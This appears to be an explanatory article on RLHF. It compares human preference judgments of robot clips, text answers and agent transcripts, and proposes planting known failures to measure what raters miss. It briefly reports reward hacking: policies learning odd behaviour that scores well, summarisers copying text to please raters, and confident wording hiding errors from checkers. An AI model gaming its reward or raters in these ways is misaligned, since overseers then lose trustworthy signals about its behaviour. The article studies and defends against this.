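# Human Preference Feedback on Robot Motion and on Text, and What Carries Over to Language Agents

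## How a comparison between two samples becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, called the policy, on people's judgments of its behaviour. A person, the rater, looks at two samples of the policy's behaviour and picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which sample a rater would pick. The reward model then scores the policy's behaviour in place of the rater, covering far more than any person could look at, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise its scores.

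The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari video games. OpenAI then applied it to text, and it became widely known with ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one part of "post-training", the stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. A newer part takes its reward from automatic checks, for instance on mathematics or code, instead of human raters.

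In the robot experiments, raters compared video clips, a second or two long, of a simulated machine hopping, crawling or falling over. For language models, they compare written answers, usually shown with the prompt. Most recently, they compare transcripts of language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A coding agent's transcript might include the files it opened, the tests it ran, the errors it encountered and a final report that the bug is fixed. The transcript reads like a long written answer, but it records actions with consequences, as a clip does.

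### The loop of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from a problem of cost. A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can pay a person to score all of it. They had people judge a tiny share and trained a reward model to fill in the rest. Three processes ran side by side:

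1. The policy acts in a simulator. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips out of this experience and sends them to a rater, who answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its new version goes back to the first process.

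To choose which pairs to send out for comparison, the team used three reward models, each trained on a slightly different draw of the data. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent out those on which the three models disagreed most. The team called this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

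The return path from the third process to the first matters more because, as a policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has yet judged. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned strange behaviour that scored well, an early case of reward hacking.

### From a click to a number

A rater's click says only which clip won. The policy needs a reward at every time step, and on the robot tasks a clip of 1.5 seconds held between 15 and 60 of them. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap with an assumption about how people choose. The reward model gives each step a number, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, from what the agent observed and what it did. The numbers add up to a total for each clip, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

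$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

If the reward model gives the first clip a total of 1.2 and the second 0.2, the gap is 1.0, and the formula gives a 0.73 probability that the rater picks the first clip. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71.

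Training compares this prediction with the actual answer. The measure is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ encodes the answer. A vote for clip 1 sets $\mu(1)$ to 1 and $\mu(2)$ to 0, a tie sets both to one half, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. In the worked example, a vote for the first clip gives a loss of 0.35 and a vote for the second gives 1.23. Each update adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the loss, and a surprising vote changes them more than an expected one. A tie gives a loss of 0.79, but would give 0.69 if the two totals were equal, so training on ties pulls the totals together.

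The 10% allowance matters most when the gap is large. With a gap of 10 and no allowance, a single vote for the lower-scored clip produces a loss of about 10. With the allowance, the loss cannot go much above 3, which limits how much one careless click can change the reward model.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding the same amount to both totals changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and the team had to normalise the rewards before using them. The rater never points to the step that made a clip good, so the reward model has to infer it statistically from steps that recur in winning clips. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it (its partial return), an assumption that later work on regret disputes.

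Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing samples than when scoring them, although a score out of ten carries more information. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked better than even perfectly accurate scores supplied by a program, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that a model had trouble fitting them. OpenAI's first team on text tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up because two good raters would use the scale differently and scores drifted as raters got used to a changing policy.

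### What the 2017 experiments achieved

The main test used eight simulated robot tasks, each of which already had a scoring formula, the true reward. The team hid this formula from the policy, trained on human answers alone, and then used the formula to measure the outcome. With 700 comparisons, the policies nearly matched policies trained directly on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was from half as useful to just as useful as an answer from a program that always picked the higher-scoring clip. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because raters were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

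The evidence for these results is weaker than it sounds, because each human-feedback curve comes from a single training run, while the others average several, and one of the authors did the rating on two of the robot tasks. The Atari games were harder, and the team got mixed results with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On Qbert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks, the policy never learned to clear the first level.

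In the famous backflip result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips over and over from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. The simulator had no scoring formula for a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that a reward the researchers wrote by hand in two hours produced a much less elegant flip. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the result is not evidence about hired raters, and the only way to check success was to watch the video. Leike, Martic and Legg, in *Learning through human feedback* (2017), estimated that a person had to review around 0.1% of the behaviour, but they thought that several hundred to several thousand pairs per task was still too many for real-world use.

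The numbers are historically impressive, but they are of little use as a guide to present-day systems because the reward model on the robot tasks had two layers of 64 units and the policies were trained from scratch.

### From robots to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Reading a passage takes longer than glancing at a robot, so they asked raters to pick the best of four candidates, which let one reading of the passage cover more candidates. Their formula makes each candidate's probability of being chosen proportional to $e^{r}$, and with two candidates it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

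On the style tasks, raters preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The summarisers mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the raters had been judging something other than what the researchers wanted. They partly blamed data quality, which they attributed to feeding answers straight into training, because a bad rater's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.

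Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore slowed the process down by sending out comparisons in large batches and retraining between batches. They also kept in close contact with the raters and went back to comparing pairs. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the task from summaries to nearly anything that customers typed into OpenAI's system. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool,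 the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore trained it on all the pairs from a prompt together. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Study | Material | Rater's task | Human data | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of robots and games | Better of two, tie, or can't tell | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game | Each time step, then summed |
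| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuations and summaries | Best of four | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | The whole text |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Better of two | 64,832 comparisons | The whole summary |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to varied prompts | Ranking of four to nine | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | The whole answer |

The last column holds the biggest change. For text, the reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a complete answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The probability of a preference depends on the gap between two such numbers, with no sum inside:

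$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

All three text teams published losses without the 10% allowance for random answers. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward model scores it only at the end. Ouyang and colleagues called this set-up a "bandit environment", the standard name for a problem with a single decision. The model receives a prompt, gives an answer and receives a reward, which ends the episode.

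Other things changed with it. Two clips in the 2017 experiments usually began from different situations, one robot upright and the other already toppling, which muddied what a preference meant. Two written answers respond to the same prompt. A robot's action also changes what it faces next, whereas in ordinary RLHF, as Lambert points out, an answer has no effect on the next prompt. And the text policies began as competent writers, so the teams added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

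$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty grows when the new policy $\pi$ makes an answer much more likely than the original model $\pi_0$ did, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. On the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Some of this simplification no longer applies to language agents. An agent's actions change files and web pages, and the results feed into its next decision, so two transcripts that start from the same task can soon involve quite different situations. Lambert notes that developers can model multi-turn exchanges as a longer sequence of decisions. Developers who train on transcripts therefore have to choose again between scoring the whole transcript and scoring its parts.

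### Is the move to language the main risk?

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the primary risk in learning preferences for language models comes from how developers adapted RLHF from control theory, where engineers steer physical systems toward defined targets. On their account, developers kept the original assumptions when they applied the methods to language, where several of those assumptions no longer hold.

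Robot control and language differ first in their targets. A control problem usually has a best solution, such as the least energy spent over an episode, while human values in language are vague or too complex to compute, and a model of preferences has no identifiable optimum. The instructions to raters reflect this difference. Christiano and colleagues (2017) told theirs that a simulated cheetah should move to the right as fast as possible, while Ziegler and colleagues told theirs that a good summary is useful and "a good summary in general". Christiano and colleagues could also use a hidden reward formula to measure how well a policy trained on human answers performed. Ziegler and colleagues could do that only in a mock experiment, where a sentiment classifier replaced the human raters and training on 20,000 to 60,000 queries worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's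 scores. For real summaries they had to ask more raters from the same pool, and they warned that this shows only that the model has learned to please such raters.

Lambert and colleagues also object that a reward function should always return the same value for the same situation, while people's preferences drift, even during a long labelling session whose answers the training treats as independent. The drifting 1-to-10 ratings fit this objection. It also applies to robot motion, since a person's preferences can drift while they compare a thousand clips.

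Their remark on partial observability has the same weakness. They mean that a language policy works from a history of tokens and never from the full state of the world, which makes the problem harder to specify. But raters can also lack information, and this happens with robots too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated robotic hand.

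The last reason is that one reward model has to represent many people's preferences, and results in social choice theory show that no way of combining preferences meets every reasonable standard of fairness. Christiano and colleagues also pooled contractors' judgments, but people have much more to disagree about in an answer on politics or medicine than in whether a cheetah is moving correctly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

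The argument is historical and conceptual, and it includes no experiment that isolates the effect of moving from robot motion to text. Its strongest points are about vague targets and pooling, but even these depend more on the goal than on the medium. The backflip was a robot task with no formula to define success, so people had to judge whether it looked right, as they do with a summary. Casper and colleagues use one framework for both robots and language models, and sort the problems by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy.

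### What the comparison rests on

An experiment that gave the same raters both robot clips and written answers could settle part of this, but none appears to exist. The evidence comes from separate studies of robot motion and of text, each with its own raters, tasks and instructions. In *FARPLS* (2024), for example, participants compared only recorded robot movements, on an interface modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues.

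The closest thing to a controlled test uses only language. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) presented pairs of chatbot answers for 100 prompts to one group of raters as text and to another as synthetic speech, with about nine ratings for each answer in each form. The two groups favoured the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Neither form did better overall, and the shifts went in different directions on different prompts. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because many pairs were close and agreement rose when the researchers counted only the clearer ones. The groups also consisted of different people. Still, if switching from reading to listening can change judgments of identical words, switching from watching a robot to reading a transcript could well have a larger effect.

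Feedback totals from the two literatures are therefore not directly comparable. Seven hundred comparisons were enough for a robot task and Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 for summaries, but this doesn't mean summaries are about 85 times harder to judge. The models differed in size, the raters chose among four texts instead of two clips, and only the robot task had a formula for checking when the task was done.

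## Choosing what raters see and finding which failures they miss

Raters can only vote against failures they notice. Suppose a robot arm lifts a jar a little faster by squeezing it dangerously hard, and the video shows the speed but not the squeeze. Raters who like quick lifts will vote for the hard grip, and the reward model will learn to score it highly. Christiano and colleagues' formula allows for random answers, but that doesn't help here because random answers favor both clips equally. Raters who can't see the squeeze will keep favoring the hard grip, so collecting more comparisons only reinforces the mistake.

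### What shows in a robot video

Raters can easily spot falls, drops and hard collisions. These change the whole picture, often for the rest of the clip, and a rater needs no knowledge of robotics to see that something went wrong. Contact force, power use and slight touches are harder to spot. The interview study in *FARPLS* gives some idea of how ordinary raters deal with these. Twelve people aged 19 to 28, most of them unfamiliar with robots, each compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm picked up a can from a table and put it in a bin, which took about 15 minutes on average. Afterwards they watched a recording of their own screen and talked through their thinking, and the researchers interviewed them about their criteria.

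| Criterion | Features that participants mentioned |
|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, distances between objects, contact force |
| Efficiency | Speed, path length, time, power use |
| Task quality | Smoothness of speed, smoothness of path, orientation of the gripper to the can, grasp position |

Every participant ranked either safety or efficiency as the most important criterion. Fewer recognised task quality as a criterion, although many had mentioned smoothness or the angle of the can while reviewing their own choices. Raters' stated criteria therefore leave out some of what influenced their choices.

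Two of the eleven features, contact force and power use, do not appear in the video. Participants said they would consider them if someone supplied the information. One said they did not know which of the arm's joints used more power, so even a perfect view of the movement would not have let that person judge power use. Another participant, during the review of the recordings, did not notice a minor collision between the can and the table. This is a single observation, and the researchers did not count how many collisions participants saw or missed, but it suggests that "collision" is too broad a category for deciding whether raters can be trusted to spot one.

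Raters who see an event must still decide whether to penalize it, and their view can change. One participant first thought the robot must never knock a can over, because it couldn't pick up a fallen can. After watching the robot push a can down and still grab it, he changed how much weight he gave to collisions.

The camera matters too. All 12 participants preferred the front view, but it was apparently not the best one for showing collisions or how close the can came to the table's edge. The labelling system built afterwards, which picks out important moments, uses a different camera for collisions and an overhead one for the table's edge. It also calculates things that no camera shows, such as a rough estimate of power use from how far the joints turn. A later trial with 42 people tested the whole system.

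### The same pairs in a headset and on a screen

*The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how the display affects people's judgments. In the study, 31 participants judged a small wheeled robot driving past boxes and a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times, in random display order: in a virtual-reality headset from the simulated person's position, on a flat screen from that same position, and on a flat screen from above.

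Participants made the same choice in the headset and the view from above on 69.2% of pairs, in the headset and the first-person video on 68.6%, and in the two flat views on 67.0%. Random choices would agree on 50%. When participants chose differently in the headset and a flat view, they tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen, and these sometimes took the robot closer to the person. Distance is hard to judge without depth, so people may not notice an uncomfortably close pass in a flat view.

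The evidence for that explanation is weak, though. Nobody saw the same pair twice in the same display, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the display from ordinary inconsistency. A rater with a fixed preference who answers wrongly 19% of the time would give the same answer twice on about 69% of pairs, even if the display made no difference. Raters' answers in the two flat views also matched each other no more often than either set matched their answers in the headset, which is odd if flatness is the main cause. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test the shift towards shorter paths for significance, because they had not controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. They had also filtered out every path that ended in a collision, so their results don't show whether people miss crashes.

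They then trained a policy on each set of judgments. The policy trained on headset judgments kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the view from above and 1.25 metres for a policy trained without human judgments. If the difference is real, feedback based on the view from above was worse than no feedback on this measure. But each figure comes from a single trained policy, and the policy based on first-person video took the longest paths, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on flat screens.

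Participants felt more confident using the headset, and 81% ranked it the most useful display. These results are a reason to expect raters to be more willing, but they aren't evidence of greater accuracy, because the study had no independent standard for which path was better.

### What 60.7% agreement can show

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) checked human choices against a hand-written reward. One person compared pairs of 1.25-second clips of a simulated drone learning to fly vertical loops. The reward favoured movement around a target circle and penalised jerky commands and drifting out of the loop's plane. The person gave 1,000 usable answers, 76 of them ties. In the other 924 pairs, the person chose the clip with the higher reward 561 times, or 60.7%.

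Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the formula. The rater had written it, so misunderstanding the task can't explain the disagreement. They argue that people judge a loop by its smoothness, timing and overall look, which are hard to put into a formula. Their explanation is reasonable, and the policy trained on the human answers did fly loops on a real drone.

But we can learn little from the figure about missed failures. Writing a penalty for jerky commands doesn't help anyone see them in a video, and Merk and colleagues note that people perceive the shape of a flight path but not its body rates (how fast the drone is rotating about each axis) or its energy use. In some of the 363 disagreements, the person probably saw a quality that the formula left out. In others, the formula may have penalized a fault that the person could not see, and some pairs must have been too similar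 for either choice to be clearly better. The system also chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, so they were probably harder to judge than average. A failure that the person didn't see and the formula didn't measure would count as agreement.

Someone could also use the same data to find the pairs in which the penalty for jerky commands decided the formula's choice, and check how the person voted on them. If the votes split evenly, the person probably didn't notice that fault.

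### Confident wording and missed errors

Researchers have measured missed failures more directly in text, where an expert can check each claim. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers from several language models. Some of the models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative, and others to sound unsure. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

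| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |

When the model was given no instruction, the crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers. When it sounded authoritative, they reported less than a tenth as many as the researchers, who found slightly more errors than they had with no instruction. The hesitant answers had fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers marked more of them as wrong.

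These are overall rates, so they don't show how often a crowdworker caught a particular error. Some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms, which would make the true catch rate even lower. The researchers also acknowledge that they were not neutral judges. Still, the gap is large, even though the instructions told crowdworkers to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The fee and the median hourly earnings imply that a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on a pair, which left little time to look anything up and may help explain the gap.

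Raters' general impressions of an answer seem to affect how factual they judge it to be. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a completely different question. Raters marked these answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is good and then find errors to match.

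Raters also gave longer answers higher scores until the answers began to repeat themselves, and a reward model can learn this preference from their votes. The evidence here on formatting is weaker. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) randomly told models to answer in bullet points and found that knowing which answers came from this instruction did not help predict which answer people would prefer. However, they recorded only the instruction and had fewer than 700 side-by-side comparisons, so they could have missed a modest effect.

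### Where readers look

Chang and colleagues also used webcams and mouse movements to track how 59 crowdworkers read the answers. On average, people gave more attention to the early part. With longer answers, they moved through the text more slowly and spent more of their time near the beginning. Some read steadily to the end, others stopped partway and went back, and a few barely read the answer at all. The last group is probably undercounted, because the researchers had already removed people who looked at too little of the text.

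Layout changed where people focused. When two answers were shown side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on the top middle of the left-hand one. The same sentence may therefore get more or less attention depending on which side it appears on, which is a reason to randomise the sides.

Studies disagree on whether raters pay more attention to the answers they choose or the ones they reject, so attention is not a clear sign of preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked mouse movements and found that raters re-read the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) used eye-tracking equipment in a laboratory and found that raters spent slightly longer reading rejected answers and glanced at them slightly more often. The results may differ because returning to an answer and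 spending longer on it are different behaviours.

These three studies show that many readers pay little attention to the later parts of a long answer. A video, by contrast, shows viewers every moment of the clip, even if they are looking at the wrong part of the screen. None of the studies tested whether people recognised an error once they looked at it.

### How many errors do raters catch?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to use the web to check the accuracy of a total of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, rising to 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more practice. Even these practised raters, with a search engine and a single sentence to check, were wrong more than one time in six. Their mistakes include false alarms as well as missed errors, so neither percentage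 is the share of errors that raters caught.

Adding raters helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. In the first round, a majority vote of five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. With five raters who each had 75% accuracy and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Many raters probably misjudged the same sentences, and adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake that most people make.

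Other studies of text also suggest that raters miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an existing dataset labelled as consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and researchers who checked the suggestions found that 128 of the summaries contained inconsistencies. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and only about a third of their marks matched, even when any overlap between the marked passages counted as a match. Either each person missed much of what the other saw or they disagreed about what an error was. Both problems make a training signal less reliable.

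Raters have an advantage with code because they can run it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look up manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

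The models that wrote the critiques also invented bugs. Reviewers who started from a model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. Present-day critics are surely better than these GPT-4 models, but that doesn't improve how well reviewers find bugs without a critic's help.

A written critique can help raters find errors or lead them to miss some, depending on what it contains. Jain and colleagues tried several kinds of assistance on 280 sentences where their AI checker was unsure of its verdict. Raters who saw only the checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, against 69.3% with no help. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy overall. When the checker was right, this raised raters' accuracy to 86%, compared with 71% unaided, but when it was wrong, they did significantly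 worse than unaided raters. In the later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw the fullest version, with reasoning, verdict and a confidence score, were less accurate than unaided raters.

### Are physical failures plain and textual ones hidden?

Many failures in robot motion are hard to see, and many errors in text are easy to spot. The common view is the reverse, and it holds for the examples people usually choose, such as a robot falling over or a false date in a fluent paragraph.

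Video may not show some physical failures, such as wasted power, a drone's jerky commands, or an excessive grip force, which could have serious consequences. A simulated hand can also appear to grasp an object that it isn't holding. Some textual failures are easy to notice, though. A program that crashes when the rater runs it produces an error message. Hosking and colleagues found that raters agreed closely about whether an answer had refused the request, scoring 0.94 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement, against 0.64 for factual errors. When one of two answers belonged to a different question, raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time.

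Some bugs are obvious when code runs, but others are easy to miss. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that is supposed to open files only inside a safe folder. It checks whether the file's path starts with the folder's name, which looks sensible but also lets a user into any other folder whose name begins with the same letters. A rater could run the function many times without noticing the bug, because it works correctly in ordinary use.

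What a rater has to do to find a failure is a better predictor of whether they will miss it than the medium is. Raters can spot a fall, a refusal or a crash at a glance. They will notice the light knock against the table or the wrong detail near the end of a summary only if they are paying attention at the right moment. They can't judge grip force or find the folder bug however closely they look, because the display doesn't contain the information they need.

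Hidden failures are easier to study in simulated motion than in text. A simulator records every contact and can usually report every force, so a robotics team can look up what its raters couldn't see. A historical claim or a medical recommendation has no such log, so somebody has to research it. Even so, none of the three robot studies here counted how many known failures raters missed. People may well miss more in text, but that is still a guess, because misses have been measured only in text.

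### Planting failures

A team can find out what its raters miss by showing them known failures. *EduPanel* (2026) did something similar in another field, asking experts to review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after planting errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

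Applied to preference comparisons, the check could run as follows:

1. List the failures that would matter in use. Raters' own criteria are a start, but engineers and safety staff should add the ones that raters cannot see and so never mention.
2. Make matched pairs in which one sample contains the failure and the other doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Include mild and severe versions.
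3. Confirm each planted failure from a simulator log, a test or an expert's research. Another rater looking at the same display might miss it too.
4. Mix the planted pairs into ordinary work without marking them, put the flawed sample on either side at random, and assign pairs to displays at random. Repeat some pairs within the same display, which would have resolved the main doubt about the headset study.
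5. Calculate the miss rate for each failure in each display, along with the rate of false alarms on clean samples.

| Failure | Matched pair | Displays to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Slight contact | Same arm movement, but the can grazes the table in one clip | Front view; side view; still image of the moment |
| Excessive grip force | Same path and speed, with a harder grip in one clip | Video alone; video with a force graph |
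| Passing too close to a person | Paths of equal length and speed, one nearer the person | Headset; first-person video; view from above |
| False statement | Same answer with one fact changed, early or late in the text | Plain text; text with search results; text with a critique |
| Hidden bug | Same program with one rare case broken | Code alone; code with test results; code with a critique |

The wording of an answer should be tested in the same way as the display. Researchers could plant the same false statement in an assertive answer and in a hesitant one, and compare how often raters miss it. This would directly measure how much an assertive tone keeps raters from noticing errors, which Hosking and colleagues could only infer from overall rates.

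Turning votes into a miss rate takes a small correction, because a rater who notices nothing still picks the clean sample half the time by luck. If raters notice the failure in a share $d$ of pairs and always vote against it when they do, the share of votes for the clean sample is

$$c = d + \frac{1-d}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad d = 2c - 1$$

If 72% of votes on a display go to the clean sample, the detection rate is therefore 44% and the miss rate is 56%. The correction also doubles the uncertainty. The 95% margin on that miss rate is about ±18 percentage points with 100 planted pairs and ±9 with 400. Votes from the same rater are not fully independent, so the real margins are wider.

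The formula assumes that the failure brings no visible advantage. In the jar example, the hard grip makes the lift faster, so raters who don't notice the grip will choose the hard-grip clip more than half the time. The remedy is a set of control pairs with the same difference in speed but a safe grip in both clips. If raters favour the faster clip just as strongly in both sets, the grip force had no effect on their votes.

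Raters may also notice a failure without voting against it. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their ratings after seeing the AI's, and did so about as often when the AI's rating was right (17%) as when it contained a planted error (21%). A team should therefore ask some raters only for a preference and ask others whether they saw anything wrong. The two groups should be separate because Hosking and colleagues found that people give different overall scores if they check for errors first. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used a lighter method in which raters of robot navigation tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Such tags can show that no rater is using a criterion, but not whether the raters overlooked it or didn't care about it.

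The result applies only to failures like the planted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that deliberately inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than bugs people had spotted in ordinary use. The latter were easier partly because the sample included only bugs that someone had already managed to spot. A sensible test set uses both kinds of bug. It will still omit failures that nobody thought of, so it is worth having a model search samples that raters have passed, as McAleese and colleagues did when they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless".

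If one display has a clearly lower miss rate, the team should use it for that failure, even if raters find another more pleasant. If raters miss the failure in every display, their votes can't train the reward model to penalize it, and the team needs an automatic check or a penalty computed directly from the log. The team also needs to test each new aid separately and repeat the test as raters gain experience, because the quotations that helped Jain and colleagues' raters at first had stopped helping by the later round.

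## Choosing how much to show and accounting for time

After choosing a display, a team still has to decide how long a stretch of behaviour to show. Time can mean three things here: when events happen within the behaviour, how fast the behaviour unfolds, and how long the rater takes to judge it. For example, a robot may drop a cup at the start or end of a clip, and two arms may carry the cup along the same path at different speeds. A written answer has an order but no speed of its own, because readers set the pace.

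### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to answer a query on average. Each experiment therefore needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

Longer clips helped training more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, so trimming the clip further saved little time. With longer clips, judging time rose roughly in proportion to length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Suppose a rater needs three seconds to understand the situation however short the clip is. A still image and a one-second clip then take about the same time to judge, but the clip shows far more. Once judging time rises with length, each extra second of video takes up time that the rater could have spent on a new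 pair.

The team also tried single frames in place of clips on the robot tasks. The policies did much worse, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program supplied the labels in that test, and missing context doesn't affect its labels, so the poor result reflects how little a reward model learns from comparing two frames rather than any difficulty people have in judging them. The evidence that people need to see movement is more anecdotal. The team found longer Atari clips easier to compare because they gave more context, and suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing, which may be why the policy never cleared the game's first level.

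*SP3O* (2026) models the trade-off mathematically. If raters can view $N$ time steps between policy updates, and each clip in a pair lasts $L$ steps, they can judge $N/(2L)$ pairs. With 6,000 steps, clips of 10 steps give 300 pairs and clips of 100 steps give 30. Very short clips leave a constant error because the rater has to guess what happens after the clip stops. Longer clips shrink that error, but the estimate gets noisier as the number of pairs falls, so the best length is somewhere in between. The analysis assumes that a rater's effort depends only on the number of steps viewed. Christiano and colleagues' experience suggests that this assumption underestimates the effort needed to judge very short clips.

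*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which participants scored clips of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The researchers found 50 steps too short to assess the behaviour and capped clips at 200 because reward learning methods tend to struggle with much longer ones. Some clips ended early because the robot had failed, so a short clip was often a bad one. A rater or a reward model could therefore rely on length instead of the movement itself. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because the endings gave away information about the goal.

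Typical clip lengths have barely changed since 2017. *S-EPOA* (2024) used 1.5-second clips, which its researchers labelled themselves, and *STAIR* (2025) used clips of about one and two seconds.

### Does every moment count equally?

The formula that predicts a rater's choice adds up the rewards in each clip, so a wobble in the first half-second lowers the total as much as the same wobble in the last. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen, and said that weighting moments by when they occur would also have been reasonable.

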